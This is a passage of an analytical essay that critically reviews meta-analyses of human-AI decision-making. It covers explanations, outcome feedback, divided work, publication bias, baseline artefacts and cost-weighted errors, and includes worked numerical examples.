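Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of explainable AI, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), as an example of research that focuses on augmentation rather than synergy, so it doesn't fill this gap.

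### How an average can hide an effect

The 2024 analysis tested each moderator in a separate regression, which can miss a feature that helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some moderators interacted (the effect of explanations might depend on the type of AI, for example), but they had too few studies to check.

The invented example from the discussion of relative ability shows how this could happen. In it, people accepted 35% of correct advice when they were wrong and 15% of wrong advice when they were right. An explanation might make all of the AI's advice more persuasive, raising both figures by 20 percentage points. Or it might help people recognise good advice, raising only the first figure.

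| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Result against the better partner: person 80, AI 70 | Result against the better partner: person 70, AI 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 15% | +1.3 | −3.7 |
| Explanation persuades | 55% | 35% | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Explanation informs | 55% | 15% | +4.1 | +1.1 |

The persuasive explanation lowers the combination's performance by 2 points when the person is stronger and raises it by 2 points when the AI is stronger. Averaging equal numbers of both kinds of experiment would show no effect, even though the explanation changed people's behaviour a great deal in both. The informative explanation produces synergy in both cases.

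An explanation may persuade people or inform them, depending on what else they know. It can sound convincing when the AI is wrong, and people who never learn the right answer have little chance of discovering the mistake.

### The reanalysis of feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people too little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after deciding. Two of six coders independently coded each experimental condition, and Berger settled disagreements.

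In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. None of the papers compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. Only three papers examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, and the others reported average performance over the whole task.

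The next table shows average synergy with and without feedback. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, each of which has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the model and its starting assumptions. The last row comes from the supplement to the preprint *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*.

| Experiments | With feedback | Without feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
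|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 2.36 |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 21 |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.59 |

The analysis starts with even odds that synergy differs between experiments with and without feedback. The Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply those odds. For all the experiments together, it is 2.36, which raises the probability of a difference from 50% to about 70%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Where the AI gave explanations, the factor is 21, which is strong evidence and raises the probability to about 95%. Where it gave none, the factor is below 1, so a difference is slightly less likely than no difference.

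Other Bayes factors compare each average with zero. The factor is 17 for explanations without feedback, which is strong evidence that these combinations did worse than the better partner. It is 4 for explanations with feedback, which is moderate evidence that the average isn't exactly zero, though the credible interval includes small losses. The factors for the two averages in the first row are 0.92 and 1.4, which is hardly any evidence either way.

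These results would help explain why explanations seemed not to matter in the 2024 analysis. Among experiments that gave feedback, those with explanations averaged 0.32 higher than those without, but among experiments that gave no feedback, they averaged 0.17 lower. Most experiments gave no feedback, so a regression on explanations alone combines a positive difference from a small group with a negative difference from a large one.

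However, the more hopeful results seem to come partly from the statistical method. Weighting the two estimates in the first row by their numbers of effect sizes gives about −0.09, whereas the 2024 analysis of the same data gave −0.23. Berger and colleagues averaged over many models, including some that allow for publication bias and some that assume no effect. This can pull estimates towards zero whether or not participants received feedback.

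### Does feedback make explanations work?

The positive estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes in what appear to be only five publications. Their tasks included predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, classifying reviews of beer and Amazon products, answering law school admission questions, and classifying images of leaves and livers.

According to the preprint's supplement, the true effects in experiments with explanations have a standard deviation of about 0.8. Even if all 24 effect sizes came from separate experiments, their average would have a standard error of at least 0.8/√24 ≈ 0.16, or a margin of error of about ±0.3. Because they come from only five publications, the real uncertainty is probably larger. A Bayesian analysis also depends on its starting assumptions, which matter most when data are scarce.

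Some of the counts also disagree. The preprint's list of feedback studies contains 11 publications instead of 10, and its effect sizes add up to 137 instead of 98. Berger and colleagues say they took their coding of explanations from the 2024 data, but they count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the 2024 supplement has 142. These differences might not matter in a large group of effect sizes, but adding or removing a few could noticeably change an average of 24.

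A more basic problem is that the experiments with feedback may also have used easier tasks, weaker AI or more motivated participants. Differences in how often people were stronger than the AI could alone produce a gap this large. Based on the 2024 average synergy of 0.46 where people were stronger and −0.54 where the AI was, we would expect synergy of 0.30 in a group where people were stronger 84% of the time, and −0.31 in a group where they were stronger 23% of the time.

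Berger and colleagues partly address this with 12 further regressions, each of which included feedback and one of the 2024 moderators. The effects kept the same direction in all 12. The 2024 supplement lists exactly 12 moderators, including which partner was stronger, so this is a relevant check. But an effect can lose most of its size without changing direction, and adding one moderator at a time can't account for several differences at once.

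Showing that feedback makes explanations useful also requires directly comparing the effect of feedback with and without explanations. Berger and colleagues analysed the two groups of experiments separately, and found strong evidence that feedback mattered in one and none that it mattered in the other. They don't report a test of whether the two effects differed. The interval for the effect with explanations runs from 0 to 0.94, so the effects could be similar.

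One of the five publications, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), comes closer to testing the claim. It compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change this. If the claim is right and participants in all these conditions received feedback, as Berger and colleagues' list suggests, explanations should have helped. A single inconclusive result doesn't refute the claim, but this study is better evidence on explanations than a comparison of different studies because its participants all did the same task.

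Berger and colleagues have good evidence that researchers have neglected learning. They cite a survey by Lai and colleagues, which found that only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decisions gave outcome feedback. Their further conclusion, that the literature underestimates the potential of human-AI combinations, is plausible but rests on much less evidence. They say that their results are correlational and that establishing a cause will take experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn. The title also became more cautious, describing learning as "crucial" in the preprint and "promising" in the published paper.

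### What people can learn in 30 cases

Feedback could help by showing people which partner is usually right and which kinds of cases each partner tends to get wrong. The second is more valuable, because people who always follow a stronger AI can at most match its performance.

Thirty cases give a person little evidence about whether the AI is more accurate than they are, or about which kinds of cases it gets wrong. If the person scores 70% alone and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, the person will see about seven cases in which only the AI is right and four in which only they are right. That difference could easily be luck. The AI will make about six errors, and the person has to work out what those six have in common. Cabrera and colleagues gave participants this information directly, in notes on the AI's weak points.

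The timing of the AI's help also affects what participants can learn from feedback. For 236 of the 370 effect sizes, participants saw the help while making their decision. They gave no separate answer of their own, so even with feedback after every case they couldn't learn how often they would have been right alone. For another 114, participants decided before seeing the AI's answer, so they could learn this from feedback.

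Berger and colleagues looked for learning in three studies that had published data on individual cases. Participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This is evidence that people adapt. To show that learning leads to synergy, researchers would also have to find that people get better at choosing when not to agree with the AI.

The authors think their estimates may be conservative because most papers average over all cases, including the early ones before people have had time to learn. Performance on later cases would better measure what feedback can achieve, which is a good reason to report results by case. But the estimates are conservative only if people in the feedback experiments did improve, and most of the papers don't provide the data to check.

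Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, and the case has to contain clues that predict the answer. Someone who labels photographs can learn the right answer at once, whereas a manager who hires an applicant may wait a year to see how well that person does and will never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. Asking a chatbot whether its answer was right doesn't count as outcome feedback, since it may repeat the error.

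Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues as an example of how to vary feedback directly. The experiment examined how outcome feedback and interpretable models affect trust in AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by Almaatouq and his co-authors, is dated a month after the reanalysis appeared and does not cite the experiment or discuss outcome feedback.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues report that people gained more from generative AI, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). In their 2024 meta-analysis, the gains with and without explanations were almost identical. Perhaps generative AI gives better explanations, or a written explanation teaches people something about the case.

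But this result concerns augmentation, and explanations can increase augmentation just by making people more willing to follow a stronger AI. In the invented example, when the AI is stronger, the persuasive explanation raises the person's gain over working alone from 6.3 to 8.3 points without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. The combination still does worse than the AI alone. So the new finding is compatible with Berger and colleagues' view that explanations need feedback to produce synergy, but it isn't evidence for that view.

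### Giving people and AI different parts of the work

Explanations and feedback are meant to help a person judge the AI's answer. Researchers can avoid the need for that judgment by dividing the work between the person and the AI in advance. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three such experiments, which gave four effect sizes with an average synergy of 0.22 (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). The other 366 effect sizes averaged −0.24, but the difference wasn't significant. With so few results, the average for divided work could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

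The three experiments divided the work in very different ways:

| Experiment | How they divided the work | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Therapists gave the AI feedback on features of a patient, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI classified some images and passed the others to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
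| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI wrote a summary and a person edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Lee and colleagues' design resembles the 1941 electroshock scale, in which a formula combined clinicians' ratings. The therapists could see things about a patient that the AI would otherwise have missed, but they didn't have to decide whether to accept its conclusion.

In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI learned both to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person. If the AI passes a share q of the images to people, and they are right on a proportion h of those images where the AI would have been right on a proportion a, then

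T − A = q × (h − a)

The combination beats the AI alone whenever people do better than the AI on the images it passes to them, even if they do worse overall. The combination was 9 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI passed half of the images to people, they must have been 18 points more accurate than the AI on those images. If it passed a quarter, they must have been 36 points more accurate. The system therefore had to be good at finding the images on which people did better.

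If the partners' errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 92% of the images. The combination's 84% accuracy is a little over halfway from the AI's 75% to that ceiling. In the four medical datasets without synergy, clinicians with AI advice closed none of the corresponding gap.

All three results also go against the 2024 pattern for relative ability. The AI was the stronger partner in the first two experiments, so we would expect a loss, but both combinations beat the AI alone. The summarisation experiment went against the pattern in the opposite direction. It is also the most like ordinary advice, since a person received the AI's complete attempt and then decided what to change. Three experiments can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a strong AI prevents synergy mainly when a person makes the final decision on every case.

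Other comparisons of the same four effect sizes are less favorable to divided work. On average, the combinations outperformed the AI alone by 0.95 but people alone by only 0.16, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.74. In the other experiments, the average gain over people alone was 0.64. The loss in Lai and colleagues' experiment lowers the 0.16 average, and with only four effect sizes, one experiment can change it considerably.

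*AutoAnalysis* provides somewhat more evidence on divided work. Experiments in which people and generative AI divided the work to some extent, for example by handling different subtasks, had higher synergy (p = 0.031) and augmentation (p = 0.005) than the others. This is the first sign from a larger collection of experiments that the 2024 authors may have been right to recommend divided work.

The result for synergy is still weak because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 27% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.031. Synergy also averages −0.35 across the experiments, so those with divided work could have higher synergy than the rest even if people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone.

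Researchers also did not choose at random which tasks to divide. A task is easier to divide if it has separate parts and people and AI are clearly good at different ones. Combining people and AI has more to gain on such a task, however they work together. The higher synergy may therefore have come from dividing the work, or from researchers dividing tasks where synergy was already easier to achieve.

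## Could bias or study design produce the result?

Removing outliers or leaving out one paper at a time can't reveal a bias that affects most of the experiments. Journals may be more likely to publish certain results, and researchers may study tasks that favour the AI. Participants may lack the information or motivation to do well, and the way analysts calculate synergy may be biased towards finding a loss. These problems differ in size, and some would mean that the true loss is larger than the published one.

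### Publication bias

Both meta-analyses include only peer-reviewed papers, so they miss experiments that researchers never wrote up or that journals rejected. If disappointing results are missing, they should come mainly from small experiments, which reach statistical significance only when they find a large effect. Large, expensive experiments are more likely to be published whatever they find.

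Analysts look for such a gap by drawing a funnel plot. It puts each effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise results at the top. Results from small experiments scatter more widely, so the points should form an upside-down funnel, symmetrical around the average. If small experiments with poor results are missing, one bottom corner of the funnel will be empty.

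Egger's test checks for this by regressing effect sizes on their standard errors. A slope far from zero means effects are systematically larger or smaller in small experiments than in big ones. The rank correlation test checks for much the same pattern using only the order of the results. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme results from the fuller side of the plot until it is symmetrical, then puts them back and adds their mirror images to the emptier side.

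| | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 meta-analysis, Egger's test | p = 0.438 | p = 0.002 |
| 2024 meta-analysis, rank correlation | p = 0.121 | p < 0.001 |
| 2026 update, Egger's test | p = 0.098 | p < 0.001 |
| 2026 update, trim-and-fill | No missing experiments | No missing experiments |

In both meta-analyses, small experiments reported larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that most researchers and journals care most about this comparison, which would explain why the tests showed asymmetry for augmentation (gains over people alone) but not for synergy (gains over the better of the two alone).

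The slopes give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. In the usual version of Egger's test, the 2024 slope for augmentation (1.96) would mean that g rises by about 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in the standard error. Judging by I² and τ², a typical standard error in these data is about 0.16. Extrapolating from there to a perfectly precise experiment would cut the average gain over people alone from 0.64 to about 0.33. Vaccaro and colleagues did not make such a correction because many of the methods can overcorrect, and a reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour praised that choice. Even so, 0.64 may well be too high.

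For synergy, the slope is −0.67, and the same extrapolation moves the estimate from −0.23 to about −0.12. But the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from −2.39 to 1.04, so the extrapolated estimate could be anywhere from a gain of about 0.18 to a loss of about 0.41. Vaccaro and colleagues take the tests to suggest that their synergy result is robust to publication bias. That interpretation is too strong, because a test this imprecise could miss a bias as large as the estimate.

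### Why these tests are weak here

A funnel plot works best when most of the scatter comes from sampling error, but very little of it does here. If every experiment had the same true effect, results with a standard error of 0.3 would spread three times as widely as results with a standard error of 0.1. But the true synergy effects in the 2024 data have a standard deviation of about 1.1. With sampling error added, the spread is about 1.10 for the precise results and 1.13 for the imprecise ones, so the funnel's sides are almost parallel and an empty corner would be very hard to see.

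High heterogeneity can also produce asymmetry without publication bias. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit, so experiments with them are probably larger than those with doctors or other professionals. Small experiments would then show larger gains even if all experiments were published.

The formula for g also adds some asymmetry. The sampling variance contains g², so a large effect gets a larger standard error. With 40 people in each of two groups, the standard error is about 0.22 when g is 0 and about 0.27 when g is 2.

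Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trim-and-fill can't establish whether publication bias affects the augmentation result. It detected no missing studies in the same data in which Egger's test found clear asymmetry, so at least one of the two methods is unreliable.

The results of Berger and colleagues, which average about −0.09, come closest to an estimate of synergy adjusted for publication bias. But their method also pulls estimates towards zero for other reasons, so it is unknown how much of the change comes from that adjustment.

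### Would publication bias favour gains?

Vaccaro and colleagues offer a more convincing argument than the tests. They expect any publication bias to favour experiments in which combining people and AI brought significant gains, so they think it unlikely that such bias produced the average loss they found. An experiment in which the combination scores well by luck overstates synergy and is more likely to be published. On this account, the true average effect is further below zero than −0.23.

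Failure also makes for an interesting paper in this field, which weakens the argument's premise that journals prefer gains. A reviewer of the team's first submission to Nature Human Behaviour listed five earlier papers on people and AI failing to complement each other. Many experiments also set out to compare two ways of presenting advice, and they can report a significant difference between the two even if people don't beat the AI alone with either one.

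The synergy estimate could also be too negative if journals favour experiments in which people with AI do much better than people alone. People gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner (0.74) than when the people were (0.46), but in the experiments with stronger AI, the combination did worse than the better partner alone. Journals would therefore publish too many experiments with negative synergy.

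A rough estimate of how much this might matter assumes that every experiment has 40 people per condition, that journals publish only significant gains over people alone, and that true gains vary around those two averages with a standard deviation of 0.63, as in the 2024 data. Under these assumptions, about 67% of the experiments in which AI did better than people would be published, compared with about 51% of those in which people did better. Correcting for this filter would move average synergy only from −0.21 to −0.15. For the corrected average to be zero, experiments with a stronger AI would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to be published as the others.

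This kind of bias could account for part of the loss, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of it. Lucky results would have the opposite effect, making the loss look smaller.

### Which experiments count

The choice of tasks could have a much larger effect. The 2024 averages were 0.46 where people were stronger and −0.54 where the AI was. With those averages, overall synergy would be zero if people were the stronger partner for 54% of the effect sizes. In the sample, they were stronger for 33%, a share that depends on what researchers decide to study.

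Another reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour pointed out that researchers tend to choose tasks that AI can do well, and predicted that human-AI combinations would rarely beat the better of the two alone as the technology improved. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a "research topic selection bias" even if there is no publication bias.

Requiring studies to report how the AI scored on its own narrows the selection. In *AutoAnalysis*, only 54 of 451 experiments (171 of the 1,955 effect sizes) met this requirement, and the other 397 measured only augmentation. If those 397 had also tested the AI alone and averaged a synergy of just +0.05, the average over all 451 would be about zero, assuming equal weights.

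Nobody knows what the 397 would have shown. A combination's lead over the better partner can't exceed its lead over people alone, so their average synergy could hardly be much above 0.5, but it could be far below zero. There is some reason to expect higher synergy in them than in the 54 experiments, which probably lean towards tasks that an AI can finish without help, but this is still a guess.

The 2024 meta-analysis also included only experiments in which the person and the AI could each attempt the task alone. This excludes cases like the non-programmers who wrote software with GPT-3, where almost any success counts as synergy. Adding about 24 such experiments, each with a synergy of one standard deviation, would cancel the average loss in the 106 experiments it included. Leaving them out makes sense for someone choosing between a capable person, a capable AI and both, but it omits evidence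 that matters a great deal to someone who can't do the job without help.

Researchers also control how good the AI is and which cases people see. In experiments where researchers invented the AI's output, synergy averaged −0.15, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.35. That is slightly better than the overall average, so there is no sign that simulated AI caused the loss.

### Did participants have enough information to choose well?

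Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers often blame participants for bad decisions without having given them enough information to make good ones. A version appeared in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

Their test is whether a perfectly rational participant could work out the best response from the information provided. The participant needs to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the truth to estimate the probability of each outcome. The best response is the one with the highest expected score given that information, even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

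One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of each flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that every mistake costs them 50 cents, but they don't know how often flights are late. The imaginary researchers find that people follow wrong advice more often when the AI explains itself, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

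Participants who don't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to follow the AI's predictions. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of lateness are correct 80% of the time and people should follow them. If only 10% are late, those predictions are correct just 31% of the time. A participant who knew that only 10% were late could ignore the AI, book every flight and be right 90% of the time, 10 points better than the AI.

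Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Another 4 didn't describe their instructions well enough to tell. A common problem was that researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on other data, then showed them a set of cases on which its accuracy was different.

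This criticism applies more to explanations of the loss than to the loss itself. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show that AI changed people's accuracy, even if participants lacked this information. By the same reasoning, if a combination scores 76% and the AI alone scores 80%, the combination did worse under those conditions. But this doesn't show that people used their information badly, because someone who doesn't know which partner is better can score below the better one without making a reasoning error.

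Better information should shrink the loss, since it can raise the combination's score but leaves the AI's score unchanged. In the bird experiment, for example, people who saw notes on the AI's weak points did better with the AI than either did alone. But there is no estimate of the average effect of better information. Berger and colleagues point out that the criticism covers some studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, without saying how many. The number would be worth knowing, because the two samples can overlap only in 2020 and 2021, the years with the large losses.

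Real workers often lack this information too. A manager who buys a screening tool may know its advertised accuracy but not its accuracy on the company's own applicants. The experiments may describe that workplace quite well but still underestimate what people could do with more information.

### Participants, pay and practice

In the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.29 for crowdworkers (−0.50 to −0.08) and −0.14 for everyone else (−0.38 to 0.10). The difference wasn't significant. Taken at face value, it implies that leaving out crowdworkers would shrink the average loss by about 0.09. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23, so there is no sign that professional expertise removes the loss. *AutoAnalysis* reports that crowdworkers gained less from AI, but that finding concerns augmentation, and the paper doesn't report a corresponding result for synergy.

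Weak incentives are another possible cause. Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues examined, 14 paid everyone a flat fee, which gives participants no financial reason to check the AI's advice carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues describe differences in incentives and attention checks as a source of noise, but inattention also biases comparisons with AI alone against human-AI teams, because it lowers people's scores with and without AI but doesn't change the AI's own score.

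Even a little inattention could matter. Suppose attentive people working with an AI would match its score of 80% on a yes-or-no task, but participants answer 10% of the cases at random. The combination's score falls to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a shortfall of 3 points is a g of −0.25, about the size of the 2024 estimate. No one has measured how often participants in these experiments answered at random, so this shows only that the effect could be large. Employees get bored too, so some of this loss would also occur in real workplaces.

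Short sessions without practice or feedback probably make the loss larger as well.

The order of the tasks could have the opposite effect. In many experiments the same people worked both alone and with AI. If they worked alone first, some of their later improvement may have come from practice. Augmentation averaged 0.74 in experiments that used the same people in both conditions and 0.52 in those that used separate groups, a significant difference (p = 0.029). Synergy averaged −0.17 and −0.29, respectively. Other explanations are possible, but if practice is the right one, experiments with separate groups give the better estimate and synergy is a little below −0.23.

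### The higher of two noisy averages

The baseline for synergy is the higher of two noisy scores, so it is too high on average. Suppose people and the AI are equally good. In any one experiment, chance will put one of them ahead, and the analyst will use that score as the baseline. A combination that is exactly as good as either alone will then appear worse. Neither meta-analysis describes a correction for this. The figures below are calculations from the normal distribution, not published estimates for these experiments.

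The higher of the two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(H, A) = (H + A)/2 + |H − A|/2

If the partners are truly equal, (H + A)/2 is correct on average, but |H − A|/2 is never negative, so the baseline is too high. Let e be the standard error of each score. If their errors are independent, the difference H − A has a standard deviation of e√2. A normal variable centred on zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected excess is therefore

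½ × e√2 × √(2/π) = e/√π ≈ 0.56e

With 50 people in each condition, the standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the excess is 0.08 standard deviations. The excess disappears quickly as one partner becomes clearly better, because chance then rarely changes which one scores higher.

| True gap between the partners, in standard errors | The same gap in standard deviations, with 50 people each | Excess in the baseline, in standard deviations |
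|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.001 |

The bias from choosing the better partner by measured scores can't explain the 2024 result. To produce a false loss of 0.23 standard deviations, the human and the AI would have to perform exactly equally in every experiment, with only six people in each condition. Their performance usually differed widely. Where the AI was stronger, it led by roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

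A small number of test cases is a more serious problem. An AI that is right 80% of the time in the long run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 30 cases, the typical number in an experiment. Suppose that everyone sees the same 30 randomly chosen cases, that people are also right 80% of the time, and that their average is measured without error. The higher of the two scores will then overstate the true accuracy by about 2.9 points on average. If the standard deviation between people is 12 points, this creates a false loss of 0.24 standard deviations for people and AI together. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce it.

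Again, this effect matters only when the human and the AI are close in accuracy. If the AI is 10 points better in the long run, the excess falls to about 0.3 points. It disappears if the researchers fix the AI's accuracy in advance, as in the experiment where the AI got 22 of 30 answers right, because the AI's score then involves no luck.

### The AI's missing variation

When everyone judges the same cases, the AI's standard deviation is zero, which can also exaggerate the loss. With equal numbers in the two conditions, the zero inflates every standardized difference from the AI by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

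At worst, if every experiment used fixed cases, a correction would shrink the estimate where the AI was stronger from −0.54 to −0.38 and leave the gain of 0.46 where people were stronger unchanged. The weighted average of the two would move from −0.21 to −0.11. This calculation leaves out the correction's effect on the weights.

This problem could therefore account for up to about half of the 2024 loss. Dividing the whole *AutoAnalysis* estimate of −0.35 by √2 still leaves −0.25, or −0.14 without the outliers.

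### What could shrink the loss and what could reverse it

The two statistical problems are probably worst in different experiments. The baseline is too high mainly when the partners are nearly equal, whereas the AI's missing variation adds most to the average loss when the combination falls far short of a stronger AI. Correcting both might bring the 2024 estimate close to zero, but gives little reason to expect a gain. Correcting for a publication filter that favours experiments with stronger AI could shrink the loss a little further, unless lucky results and practice effects have already made the published loss too small.

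Better-informed or more attentive participants could raise the combination's score enough to turn a loss into a gain in a particular experiment. There isn't enough evidence to say how often this would happen.

The selection of experiments is the most plausible reason the average could change sign. Even if every published result is correct, the sign would change if people were the stronger partner in a little over half of the tasks instead of a third.

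## What does the average say about a particular human-AI system?

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know how well its own doctors will perform with it on its own patients. The 2024 average is a poor guide to that, even if it is unbiased, because results varied so much between experiments.

### The average and the next result

The published interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is a confidence interval for the average true effect. A prediction interval is the range likely to contain the true effect in one new comparison of the same general kind, so it also has to allow for the variation between true effects. If SE is the standard error of the average and t is about 2, the 95% intervals are:

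confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

For synergy, SE is 0.08 and τ² is 1.19. The margin is therefore about 0.16 for the average but about 2.2 for a new result. Running four times as many experiments would roughly halve the first margin and barely change the second.

Vaccaro and colleagues report no prediction intervals. The intervals in the next table are calculated from the averages and variances in their supplement, under the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution.

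| Comparison | Average g | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Share of new results above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |
| The same, where the AI is stronger | −0.53 | −0.71 to −0.35 | −2.8 to 1.7 | 32% |
| The same, where people are stronger | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.58 | −1.0 to 1.8 | 71% |
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | −0.6 to 1.9 | 84% |

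(The averages in the second and third rows come from separate models for the two groups, so they differ slightly from the −0.54 and 0.46 in the main regression.)

About 42% of new results should show synergy, although the average is clearly negative. By the same calculation, about 40% should show a loss of more than half a standard deviation and about 25% a gain that large, so a small loss like the average is not typical.

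These shares are rough. The 42% is encouragingly close to the 44% of accuracy results on decision tasks that did show synergy. But the same method implies that 21% of combinations do worse than both people alone and AI alone, while only 16% do worse than people alone. That is impossible, because any combination that does worse than both also does worse than people alone. The true effects evidently don't follow a normal distribution on every comparison.

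Knowing which partner is stronger improves the forecast considerably, from 42% to either 32% or 71%, but the intervals remain wide. The *AutoAnalysis* paper reports I² but not τ², so the same calculation isn't possible for generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in that paper that the variation limits what their averages imply "for any particular application".

### Would one partner alone have been better?

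In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, on the kinds of performance that researchers measured, it would have been better to use either a human alone or an AI alone than the combinations in the experiments. This is true on average and with hindsight, but a manager has to choose between the human and the AI beforehand.

Suppose an insurer's staff assess 80% of claims correctly on their own. A vendor advertises an AI that is right 88% of the time, but it would be right on only 72% of this insurer's claims, which differ from the vendor's test cases. Staff who use the AI assess 78% correctly. A meta-analysis would record a loss of 2 points against the staff alone. If the insurer reads that combinations underperform, trusts the advertised 88% and switches to the AI alone, its accuracy falls from 78% to 72%. To match the combination on average by choosing either the staff or the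 AI alone, it would need a 75% chance of picking the more accurate one, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 72 = 78.

No blanket rule would have worked in the 2024 data either. Always using people alone would have given scores 0.64 lower than the combinations, and always using the AI alone about 0.30 lower, though the interval for the second estimate just includes zero.

Wrongly replacing a combination with the AI alone also does more harm than wrongly keeping the combination. Where the AI was stronger, it beat the combination by 0.53 standard deviations. Where people were stronger, the AI alone fell short of the combination by 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76). Taken at face value, these figures imply that switching to the AI alone improves expected performance only if the probability that the AI is the stronger partner is above 2.20/(2.20 + 0.53), or about 80%. This threshold is approximate because the two figures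 are based on different standard deviations. Where people were stronger, the combination on average beat them too, so even a manager who was certain that people were the stronger partner would have had no reason, on accuracy, to take the AI away.

The best remedy is to test people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised experiments to compare the three options. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 76% accuracy, such an experiment needs about 1,700 cases for each option. A pilot with 50 would provide almost no evidence about a difference of that size.

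### When some errors cost much more than others

Most of the results measure accuracy, which weights all errors equally and leaves out the cost of a person's time. A combination that is one percentage point more accurate than either the person or the AI alone may not be worth the cost if it needs an extra hour of a specialist's work on each case.

In the correspondence that Nature Human Behaviour published with the paper, the reviewer who said that averages miss rare errors also argued that algorithms may already beat people on average at radiology or bail decisions, and that people stay involved because of worries about "tail performance", meaning errors in unusual cases. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. On this view, the fact that a combination scores below the AI alone is not an argument against keeping people involved.

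When the editors asked for a response, the authors pointed to their measure of augmentation as suitable for settings where full automation is not an option. This doesn't answer the objection, because augmentation is also an average. A doctor with AI could make fewer errors than a doctor without it and still make more fatal ones. The authors also added a passage to the paper recommending composite measures, which weight each kind of error by how serious its consequences are expected to be. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't change what the existing ones measured.

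A hypothetical pharmacy shows how far accuracy and cost can diverge. An AI checks 10,000 prescriptions, either alone or with a pharmacist who makes the final decision. A minor error, such as a needless call to a doctor, costs $20, while a dangerous one costs $50,000. The pharmacist is paid $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription.

| | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 96% | 94% |
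| Minor errors | 390 | 596 |
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of minor errors | $7,800 | $11,920 |
| Cost of dangerous errors | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Pharmacist's time | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $507,800 | $231,920 |

The combination halves the number of errors again and costs less than half as much. It remains cheaper as long as a dangerous error costs more than about $4,000.

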